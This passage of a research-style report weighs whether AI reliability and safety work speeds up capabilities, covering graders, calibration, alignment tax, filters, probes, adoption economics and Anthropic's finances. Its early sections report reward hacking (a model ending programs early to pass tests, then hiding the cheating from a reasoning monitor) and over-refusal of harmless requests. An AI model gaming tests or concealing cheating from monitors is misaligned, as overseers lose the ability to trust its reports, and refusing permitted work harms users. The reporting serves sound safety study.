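The two checkers were trained on different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment with matched data gave the same ranking. Lightman and colleagues called the result a negative alignment tax because the method they considered safer also performed better. The step checker improved results by choosing better among the solutions, without changing the model that wrote them.

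Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program marks the answers, changes the model itself. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's success rate on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training. The company also tried using separate checkers for each reasoning step, but found it did not need them and abandoned them, partly because the model learned to exploit them.

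Researchers disagree about how much of this gain is reliability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given enough attempts. The training had apparently made the models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original never did. Both groups used models that are small by current standards, so neither result shows how much of the gain is reliability in frontier models. Either way, this training made models both more reliable and more useful for hard problems.

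The method works best where a program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can become very good at carrying out checkable steps without learning which problems are worth working on.

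Even a program can be a poor grader. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for each complaint it resolves, and the program counts a complaint as resolved when the customer stops writing. The agent can earn the reward by closing the conversation without paying the refund. If the program instead compares the payment with the company's policy, the agent has to learn to work out the correct sum. Fixing the grader removes an incentive to cheat and trains the model better in the task itself.

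OpenAI researchers tested such a repair in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). Their model had learned to pass coding exercises by ending the program before all the tests had run. They added a second model that read the first model's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. With light training against this monitor, the first model became more capable and better behaved. With heavier training, it continued to cheat but stopped mentioning this in its reasoning. A better reward can therefore improve capability and behaviour until the model learns to hide its cheating from the monitor.

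Fixing cheating may lower a model's measured capability at first, because false successes no longer count toward its score. METR uses software and human reviewers to check for cheating before it publishes a model's time horizon. A developer who skipped this check would overestimate the model's capability and might choose the wrong training method for the next one.

General techniques are more likely than narrow datasets to advance the frontier because their gains spread to more tasks. A dataset of refund disputes will mostly help with refunds, and perhaps with similar customer-service work. A better way to grade reasoning can help with any task that has a similar structure, including tasks its inventors never considered.

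### Learning to say "I don't know"

A model can make fewer false statements because its knowledge is greater, its confidence is more accurate, or its reports of its own uncertainty are more honest. Only greater knowledge is clearly a gain in capability.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of the problem on tests that count only right answers and so reward guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer would still earn one point and an abstention none, but a wrong answer would lose points:

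*penalty = t / (1 − t)*

If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right would score 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should abstain. At 95 percent, it would score +0.5 on average by answering, so it should answer.

OpenAI's summary of the paper shows that models with similar accuracy, the traditional measure, can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, o4-mini answered 24 percent of questions correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent, so it made about a third as many errors. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of training a model to abstain.

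Training can improve a model's calibration without reducing its accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their confidence along with each answer. The ordinary reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct, made calibration worse. Subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence from that reward made the models much better calibrated with no loss of accuracy.

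Abstaining on a single question adds nothing to what a model can do. It may help in a long job, because an agent that detects its own uncertainty can look up the refund policy or ask a clerk before continuing. The lookup turns a likely error into a correct step, and the step formula then applies. This requires something or someone to consult. An agent that stops to ask about every tenth refund may be reliable, but it won't finish a long job alone.

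### What safety can cost

The term "alignment tax" is older than reasoning models. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI used the term for drops in performance on some standard language tests. Later experiments on refusal training found much larger drops.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model safer. The model initially gave harmful answers to about 60 percent of dangerous requests. Further training on direct refusals with almost no reasoning cut that share to under 1 percent, but average accuracy on mathematics and science tests fell from about 63 to 32 percent. Training the model instead on safe answers with full reasoning reduced accuracy by only 7 percentage points, but it still answered about 31 percent of dangerous requests harmfully.

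The contrast suggests that the kind of training data matters a great deal. A model trained only on brief refusals may learn to reason less on every task. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid this by restricting how training could change the model. They used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs little compute, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Their models learned to refuse dangerous requests about as well as under full fine-tuning and kept their reasoning ability. Much of the loss in reasoning ability reported in *Safety Tax* may therefore come from a crude training method rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and skill.

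Older evidence from image recognition shows that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a model on pictures with tiny alterations designed to fool it. Accuracy on altered pictures rose from 3.5 to 45.8 percent, but accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. A company whose customers upload mostly ordinary pictures might reasonably decide against such training.

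Models are also less useful when they refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, Meta's model at the time, refused 38 percent of them outright. The model still had the knowledge, but a programmer whose question it refused got no benefit from it. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix this.

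Filters outside the model avoid retraining it, but they use computing power and can block good answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described filters that raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues lowered the refusal rate to 0.05 percent and cut the filter's computation to a fortieth of that used by a simpler baseline design.

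By the step formula, if refusals occurred at random and each one ended the job, a rate of 0.38 percent would stop half of an agent's jobs within about 180 exchanges, and a rate of 0.05 percent would do so within about 1,400. Real refusals cluster around subjects such as biology, so at either rate they would rarely interrupt an agent that handles refunds but might be noticeable to a biologist.

Whether reducing the tax counts as a capability gain depends on what the model is compared with. A lower-tax filter makes the filtered model more useful, but no more capable than it was without a filter. The work can still speed up capabilities progress if the developer would otherwise have kept the old filter. If the developer would have released the model without any filter, even the new one adds a small tax.

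### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly so that people can detect dangerous or deceptive behaviour that its answers don't reveal. Their work could also help engineers design better models, and there is some evidence that it has.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. This is one way models pick up patterns within a conversation. Other researchers then used simple tests of this ability to look for alternatives to attention, the compute-intensive mechanism that lets a model relate each word to all the others. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues used these tests to help design one such alternative in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). It matched a standard model's language performance with 20 percent less compute when trained on passages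 of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

That experiment used small models, and most leading models still rely on attention. A 20 percent saving would be valuable if it held for large models. But interpretability supplied only part of the idea, and there is no well-documented case of it being the main source of a frontier model's gain in accuracy. The side effect of interpretability research on capabilities looks small so far, but it could grow if researchers come to understand models well enough to redesign them.

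Its contribution to monitoring is easier to see. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether a user is seeking help with a cyberattack. The model has already done most of the computing, so a probe adds little. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes often failed on long conversations, and they developed versions that worked better. Google now uses probes informed by this work to detect misuse of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues also combined probes with other filters, which helped lower the cost of running them. A probe that only reads the model's activity doesn't change its abilities, but a cheap monitor may let a company release the model sooner or to more people.

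### Side effects compared

The table rates each kind of work by its direct effect on what a model can do. The ratings are rough because a gain in mathematics and a loss in image recognition can't be measured in the same unit.

| Kind of work | Capability side effect | Does the rating rest on an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing errors per step in long tasks | Large | Partly: the step formula, plus tests by Sinha and colleagues on running sums |
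| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Large | Yes: models before and after training |
| Checkers of reasoning steps | Large in 2023, probably smaller now | Yes for 2023; the current rating is a judgement |
| Repairs to graders that models can cheat | Positive, possibly large | Yes for the direction; the size is a judgement |
| Interpretability used in model design | Small | Yes, but only on small models |
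| Rewards for accurate confidence | None found | Yes: the same training with and without the reward |
| Probes that monitor a model | None | No: it follows from leaving the model unchanged |
| Training to abstain | Slightly negative on traditional scores | No: a comparison of two different released models |
| Filters outside the model | Slightly negative, through refusals and computing costs | Yes for the costs, which Anthropic measured |
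| Refusal training with full fine-tuning | Negative, from 7 to 31 points | Yes |
| Refusal training with LoRA | Little or none | Yes |
| Training image models to resist altered pictures | Negative, about 8 points | Yes |

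## Do people use AI more when it is more reliable?

People probably do use AI more when it is more reliable, but the effect varies greatly between jobs. People already use unreliable AI where mistakes matter little or are easy to spot, so making it more reliable changes little there. But a small improvement can determine whether anyone uses AI at all for jobs where a mistake has serious consequences. Reliability work that adds nothing to capability, such as training a model to state its confidence accurately, may therefore increase use. The theory behind this is fairly strong, but the evidence is weaker because most of it comes from surveys and snapshots of existing use.

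### When handing over a job pays

Suppose a retailer gains *v* dollars each time its agent handles a refund correctly, loses *C* dollars each time the agent fails, and spends *c* dollars per refund on checking. *C* is the damage that remains despite the check, so careful checking raises *c* but lowers *C*. If the agent succeeds with probability *R*, the retailer's average gain per refund is:

*R × v − (1 − R) × C − c*

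Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, use a similar formula that also counts the trouble of switching between programs. Using the agent pays when the gain is above zero, which means:

*R > (C + c) / (v + C)*

Let *v* be $10 and *c* be $1. If a failure costs $90, the agent has to succeed more than 91 percent of the time. If a failure costs $990, perhaps because wrong payments lead to legal disputes, it has to succeed more than 99.1 percent of the time.

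Very small gains in reliability matter near the threshold. When a failure costs $990, an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time loses the retailer $1 per refund on average, while one that succeeds 99.2 percent of the time earns it $1. A difference of 0.2 percentage points, which would look like noise on most benchmarks, therefore determines whether the retailer gives the agent all of these refunds or none.

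The same rule gives the most expensive failure that a customer can accept at each success rate:

| Success rate | Largest acceptable cost of a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | $80 |
| 99% | $890 |
| 99.9% | $8,990 |
| 99.99% | $89,990 |

Each tenfold cut in errors lets the retailer use AI for jobs with roughly ten times as much at stake. How much this increases AI use depends on how many such jobs exist. A sock retailer may have no refunds of around $8,990, while an insurer may have thousands of claims that size.

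Rare disasters can make up most of the average cost of using an agent. If an agent mistakenly refunds a million dollars once in 10,000 jobs, this error alone costs the retailer an average of $100 per job, ten times what the retailer earns from a correct refund. A $200 limit on payments would make the retailer more likely to adopt this agent than removing every other mistake would. Limiting the harm from failures can therefore matter more for adoption than raising the success rate, and the retailer can limit some of that harm with ordinary software.

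### Why people use tools that often fail

Coding assistants spread while they still made frequent mistakes. This is consistent with the adoption rule, because a programmer can run the suggested code, see that it fails and delete it. If a bad suggestion wastes only $1 of the programmer's time, and *v* and *c* are as before, the threshold is 2/11, or about 18 percent, so a tool that is wrong three times in four would still be worth using.

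Greater reliability mainly lets these users stop checking the AI's work. Suppose a $1 check catches every wrong refund, and a wrong refund costs $1 to correct if caught but $90 if it goes through. Each error caught saves $89, so checking is worthwhile as long as more than one refund in 89 is wrong. The retailer should drop the check once the agent is right about 98.9 percent of the time, or 99.9 percent if an uncaught error costs $990. Until then, human time limits how much the retailer can use the agent. A clerk who needs a minute per refund can approve 480 in an eight-hour day.

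Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how checking affects jobs that have several steps. In their model, AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps, and a worker checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again. The worker's expected time is therefore:

*time for one check / (chance of success on step 1 × chance on step 2 × …)*

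In one of their examples, each of two easy steps takes 8 units of time by hand or 6 to check, and the AI succeeds at each 70 percent of the time. Checking a single step until the AI succeeds takes an average of 6/0.7, or 8.6 units, compared with 8 by hand, so the firm leaves the step to a person. If the AI does both steps, one 6-unit check covers them, and the AI succeeds at both 49 percent of the time. This takes an average of 6/0.49, or 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand, so the firm gives both steps to the AI. The switch happens at a success rate of about 61 percent per step, so the firm uses no AI at 60 percent and gives it both steps at 62 percent.

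The order of the steps matters too. If a step that the AI does badly has to come between the two easy ones, the firm does everything by hand, even though the AI is no worse at the easy steps. A firm can also give AI a step that a person does better, because stopping for that person would cost more than the extra failures. Demirer and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI may have little effect on a firm for some time and then suddenly have a large one.

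Their model assumes that failed attempts do no harm and that the worker recognises a bad result, so it fits writing a data analyst's report better than issuing a refund.

### Why one weak step lowers the value of the others

The economic idea behind these chains is older than modern AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, started from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. He described production in which every task has to go well for the product to keep its full value:

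*expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*

Each *q* is the share of the value that remains, on average, after a worker does that task. Suppose a refund involves three tasks: understanding the complaint, finding the order and calculating the payment. If each has a quality of 0.95, the refund keeps about 86 percent of its value. If the quality of the calculation falls to 0.5, the refund keeps about 45 percent, even though the other two tasks are done as well as before.

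Because Kremer's model multiplies the qualities of tasks together, improving one task is worth more when the others are done well, a property called complementarity. Raising the third task's quality from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 10 percent of the full value if the other two are perfect, but only 2.5 percent if both are at 0.5. Halving the quality of two tasks thus cuts both output and the reward for improving any other task by 75 percent.

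Capability and reliability can be complements in the same way. Suppose the current model can do only jobs worth $10, while a better one can do jobs worth $100. If both succeed half the time and failures cost nothing, the better model adds $45 per job. If both succeed 90 percent of the time, it adds $81. Raising the success rate from 50 to 90 percent adds $4 on the $10 job and $40 on the $100 job. So the more reliable a company's models are, the more it gains from making them more capable, and vice versa.

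Kremer's model also predicts that better workers will make more complicated products, because they are less likely to spoil them. He uses this to explain why rich countries specialise in aircraft and poor ones in textiles. By analogy, firms should give longer and more valuable workflows to more reliable AI. When production happens in stages, the most skilled workers should do the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most earlier work. A retailer that lets an AI agent draft refunds but has a clerk send the payments follows the same logic.

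Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. This is less plausible for AI, because a mediocre model can make up for its errors by trying repeatedly when a program can check each attempt. Complementarity should therefore be stronger for refunds and legal advice than for code that comes with good tests.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a newsletter post by aleximas, gives the algebra. If a job has two tasks and quality is proportional to the time spent, automating one task doubles the quality of the other. Output then rises as long as the machine does its task more than half as well as the worker did.

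This result suggests that firms will adopt quite unreliable AI, but that depends on how much the worker can improve at the remaining task. If a clerk already does both tasks at a quality of 0.98, automating one lets the clerk raise the other only to 1. Output then rises only if the machine's quality is above 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, so the machine can be only slightly worse than the clerk. Like Demirer and colleagues, Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate tasks in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly.

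### Users who cannot see where a tool fails

So far we have assumed that the customer knows how often the agent succeeds on a given job. Usually a customer knows only an average, and AI can do well on one request and badly on another that looks almost the same. People call such a tool "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar.

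Gans, who is a different author from the Gan of the compute scenario, compares such a tool to a bridge. The pylons are questions that the model can answer correctly. The planks between them are its guesses at related questions, and long planks sag dangerously. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who crosses the whole bridge spends 80 percent of the distance on long spans. Weighted by distance, the average is 6.8 metres:

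*0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8*

A person who needs this average to be below 6 metres will rightly stay off the bridge, even though it looks safe in a test that counts every span once. If they could see the pylons, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Similarly, people who can't tell where an AI tool is reliable avoid it even where it works.

In the full model, the pylons are placed at random with density λ, and *q* measures how much error the user can tolerate. Someone who can't see the gaps should use the tool only if 3λ*q* is at least 1. Their average gain per task is then 1 − 1/(3λ*q*), where 1 is the gain from a tool that makes no errors. A more capable model with more pylons is worth nothing to this person if 3λ*q* is still below 1. Someone who can see the gaps gains at any density. When 3λ*q* is exactly 1, Gans's formulas imply that this user would give the tool about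 61 percent of tasks and get about a third of the gain from a perfect tool, while someone who can't see the gaps would gain nothing.

Below the threshold, visible reliability and capability are complements, because additional knowledge is more valuable when the model's confidence is accurate. Above it, they are substitutes, because most tasks already go well and a user who can avoid the worst ones gains less from a better model. Reliability research therefore doesn't always make capability gains more valuable.

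Greater reliability doesn't always increase use. A person just above the threshold for using an AI tool, who can't tell where it will fail, gives it every task. If the tool starts to signal its weak spots accurately, that person will stop giving it about 39 percent of tasks and be better off. An AI company that trains its model to say "I don't know" might see some customers use it less, at least on the tasks where it was failing.

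Companies can also close the gaps instead of marking them. In Gans's model, spacing pylons evenly instead of randomly halves the average error, the same improvement as doubling the number of randomly placed pylons. Once an AI model has many pylons, closing the remaining gaps becomes more valuable relative to adding pylons at random. For a company with a large model, targeted reliability work may be a cheaper way to win customers than further scaling.

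The model shows how jaggedness could limit use but doesn't measure how much it does. It arranges all tasks along a single line, and nobody knows where real customers stand relative to the threshold. It is still hard to show customers when they can rely on an agent, since agents' stated confidence poorly predicted their failures in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. Customers can learn from experience where an agent fails, but Gans argues that this takes a long time when tasks vary widely.

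### Could outside audits widen use?

A customer who can't judge a model may trust someone who can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that independent experts with access to confidential information should check AI companies' safety and security claims. They expect this to make models safer and also to widen investment and deployment, for several reasons:

- Many customers could rely on one assessment instead of each paying for its own.
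- A customer could show after an accident that it had taken reasonable care, which is hard while legal standards remain unsettled.
- Insurers, some of which exclude harm from AI, would get the data they need to price it.
- Careful developers could prove that they are careful. At present, a careless rival can make the same claims at less expense.

The first reason lowers *c* in the adoption rule, and the second lowers *C*. If an audit record cut the expected cost of a failure from $990 to $490, the threshold would fall from 99.1 to 98.2 percent. An agent that succeeds 98.5 percent of the time would then become worth using without itself changing.

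This is an argument rather than a measurement, and some of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures. An audit of a developer also gives a retailer little evidence about how an agent will handle the retailer's refund policy. It assesses the developer as a whole, which may persuade a hesitant customer to start using AI but doesn't show which tasks the AI is less reliable at. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and say that the top two, which offer the most confidence, are not yet feasible. Audits could also reduce use if they expose problems that customers didn't know about, though lower use may then be the right result.

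### What users and developers report

Unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025, then sorted their answers. Each person could name several concerns. Unreliability came up in 26.7 percent of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent and loss of human autonomy at 21.9 percent. The category covers invented facts, false citations, and the complaint that having to check the output takes away the benefit of using it. That last complaint is about *c* in the adoption rule.

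The survey doesn't show that unreliability reduces use, because everyone in it was already a user. People who had given up on AI because of its mistakes were unlikely to take part, so the survey may understate how many people are put off by errors. But those who complained had still found AI worth using for something. 81 percent of respondents said AI had made some progress towards what they wanted from it, and the largest group of successes included many developers who could now build more on their own. Their answers fit the case of the programmer who can throw away bad code.

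Businesses that build agents also worry about reliability, and in response they limit what the agents do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 interviews with teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), reliability was the top development challenge. In 68 percent of cases, agents took at most ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. By the step formula, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step would finish ten steps without error about 90 percent of the time but 100 steps only 37 percent of the time, so ten is a sensible limit for a fairly good agent.

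So unreliability had not stopped these teams from using agents, but it had kept the agents on short jobs under supervision. Better reliability might lead to longer jobs and fewer checks before it brings in more customers, and a count of how many firms use AI would miss this. The study also found that teams made their agents reliable through the design of the whole system, such as human approval and limits on payments, rather than through advances in algorithms. Some of the reliability that customers need therefore comes from their own engineers, and AI companies' research accounts for only part of the extra use. The survey dates from 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks.

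Companies that sell AI products often don't know how reliable those products are. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies connected to a startup accelerator, out of 50 invited. Seventeen (63 percent) reported low confidence because they lacked reliable ways to evaluate their products, and only three had structured test data with automatic evaluation. The sample is small and the companies are young, but the results suggest a problem that better models alone won't solve. A company that can't measure an agent's success rate can't tell when the agent has passed the threshold, so it may keep the human check longer than necessary or drop it too soon.

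### What people say and what they do

Firms also hold back from using AI for reasons that seem to have little to do with errors, including cost, a lack of skills and the difficulty of reorganising work. Demirer and colleagues cite an experiment in which startups all had the same AI tools and training, and researchers varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI. The results fitted an older finding that new information technology raises productivity mainly when firms also change how they work. If so, firms may not use a more reliable agent much more until they reorganise jobs around it.

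But a firm may name one obstacle to using AI and then adopt it because something else changed. Suppose a retailer has to spend $100,000 to connect an agent that handles refunds to its payment system, and each failure costs $990. At 99.2 percent reliability, the retailer earns $1 per refund and needs 100,000 refunds to recover the money. At 99.5 percent, it earns $4 per refund and needs only 25,000. A manager might truthfully tell a survey that cost was the obstacle, and then adopt the agent because it had become more reliable. Conversely, someone who complains about errors may not increase their use of AI once the errors are fixed, because the real limit is a shortage of suitable work.

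Records of what people delegate to AI avoid this problem. Demirer and colleagues combined human ratings of which tasks AI can do with data on the tasks for which people used Claude. The steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. Among similar steps, AI was also more likely to do those in workflows where it did the neighbouring steps. People used AI for a smaller share of the work when the steps suited to it were more scattered. We should expect these patterns if checking and the risk of failure influence AI use.

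These are comparisons between workflows at one time, so they don't show that use rose when reliability improved. Neighbouring steps may also go to AI together for other reasons, such as sharing the same software. For one of their two datasets, the researchers used a language model to put the tasks in order, although its order largely matched the one in documented business processes.

The effect of reliability is hard to isolate by comparing use before and after a model release, because a release usually changes several things at once. GPT-6 Astra, for example, guessed far less than its predecessor but was also better at long tasks, and either improvement could have attracted customers. A better test would randomly give some customers a version with fewer errors and others the old one, at the same price and with the same abilities, and record how much work each group gave the model and how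 much of it they still checked.

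## Does revenue from reliable products speed up the next models?

Revenue from more reliable products probably speeds up the next models, but the effect is likely to be modest and could reverse for a while when chips are scarce. Extra sales let a company spend more and persuade investors to supply more money. The company then orders more chips, gives some of them to its researchers, and finishes its next model sooner. Company accounts now document the middle steps fairly well, but how much revenue reliability brings in and how much extra chips speed up research are still assumptions.

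The most detailed accounts are those of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American securities regulator in October before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the filing in Parekh (2026), *AI*. An amended version reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

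### How much of the growth comes from reliability?

A company's accounts don't show why customers paid for its products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. His claim is plausible, but he has an interest in customers believing it.

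Outside observers mostly give other reasons. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, the biggest catalyst. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credits demand for coding and, more recently, Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

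If coding drove the growth, reliability in the ordinary sense probably explains less of it. Programmers can easily test an agent's work, so they were already using tools that often failed. But the Morningstar analyst also describes customers deploying more agents to complete more steps, and an agent can finish a long job only if it makes few errors per step. Some of the demand for coding agents is therefore demand for reliability, even though most people would call it demand for capability.

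Anthropic's existing customers have also greatly increased their spending. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's earlier spending, usually from a year before, so the group's spending had grown about ninefold. Spending would grow if customers tried an agent on small jobs and gave it larger ones once they trusted it. It would also grow if the models simply became able to do more, or if a company that had bought Claude for ten programmers extended it to a thousand.

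Price is another possible cause. Anthropic stated in the prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5 (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Lower prices attract more use but reduce the revenue from each use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

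Reliability can reduce revenue in a similar way, because AI companies charge mainly for the amount of text a model processes. Suppose a customer repeats a job until the agent gets it right. On average, the customer pays for two attempts per finished job at a 50 percent success rate, but only 1.25 at 80 percent. The AI company then earns 37.5 percent less per finished job, so customers have to order 60 percent more jobs for its revenue to stay the same.

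It is uncertain whether greater reliability would raise revenue much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, so a 1 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 percent. If customers respond to fewer retries as they would to a price cut, revenue will barely rise. For a larger increase, reliability would have to make agents worth using for jobs that customers would not have given them at any likely price, such as sending refunds without a clerk's approval.

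The third-quarter slowdown shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144 percent the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to rivals'. He says people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. "Quality" here includes both capability and reliability.

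Customers can act on such judgements quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut their usage with little or no notice, so a serious fault in an agent could lower revenue within weeks.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much reliability contributes to revenue growth, so any figure is a guess. If a reliability improvement added 20 percent to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, for example, revenue without it would have been $14.1 billion instead of $17 billion, and the improvement would explain about half of the growth since the second quarter. That would be a large effect for one quarter's work, but 20 percent spread over a year in which revenue grew twelvefold would be a small contribution.

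### Investors pay first

Revenue matters to an AI company partly because it shapes what investors expect. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, while financing brought in $110.8 billion, about 28 times as much. By the end of June, the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Parekh's figures.

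This weakens the simplest version of the revenue argument, because a company with over $130 billion to spend can train a model without waiting for customers to pay. If reliable refund agents had earned Anthropic an extra billion dollars in June, its researchers would probably have had much the same chips in July.

But investors supplied the money because they expected large sales later, and present sales are some of their best evidence for that. A product can change these expectations for a whole industry, as ChatGPT did after 2022. Reliability could have a similar but smaller effect if it persuaded investors that businesses will give AI valuable work. One dollar of sales might then lead to several dollars of investment. But investors may care mostly about capability and assume that somebody will fix the errors, in which case reliability would have little effect on investment. The prospectus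 can't settle this, because it records what investors paid and not what would have changed their minds.

Expectations can also fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers may be unable to keep scaling up models if revenue disappoints and investors hold back. Investors became more nervous in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed worries about financing and the returns on AI spending, but also about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

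The fall shows that the price of capital for AI companies depends on expected returns, but it is weak evidence about reliability in particular. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares began trading two days later, after a sale of 980 million at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. A company with fast-growing sales could still find buyers in a bad month, when a weaker company might have had to delay its next data centre.

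### Turning money into chips

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has earned or raised. Rijo reports that its purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September, total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although the payments are spread over many years. Tully (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that about 70 percent of $630 billion in contracts in the original filing was non-cancellable.

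Anthropic could sign these contracts for chips that do not yet exist because it and its suppliers expected its sales to grow. It now needs those sales to pay for the chips. Kahn quotes the company's prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." This gives Anthropic a strong reason to fund reliability research, because if customers dropped an agent after a costly mistake, the company would still have to pay for chips it cannot return.

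Long contracts also delay the effect of new revenue. Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips. If a reliability improvement raises sales this winter, most of the chips bought with the added revenue may arrive after the next model is finished.

A company can get some compute within months by paying more for it. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. That was nearly as much as its entire compute bill for the previous quarter, which was $5.6 billion according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The short-term compute and $2 billion of accounting charges for charitable donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567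 million.

Buying chips at short notice may not speed up the field as a whole, because chipmakers can produce only a limited number each quarter. Anthropic told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive". If it outbids a rival for a data centre, it speeds up its own research but slows the rival's. The total supply of compute grows only when higher demand leads suppliers to build more factories and data centres, which can take years.

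Power and training data may also run short before money does. Bengio and colleagues name energy and data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress by 2030. A data centre can't run without a grid connection, and more product revenue does little to speed up the construction of a power station. When power or data is the limit, extra revenue makes AI companies richer or raises the price of electricity, without making the next model arrive much sooner.

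### Customers and researchers compete for the same chips

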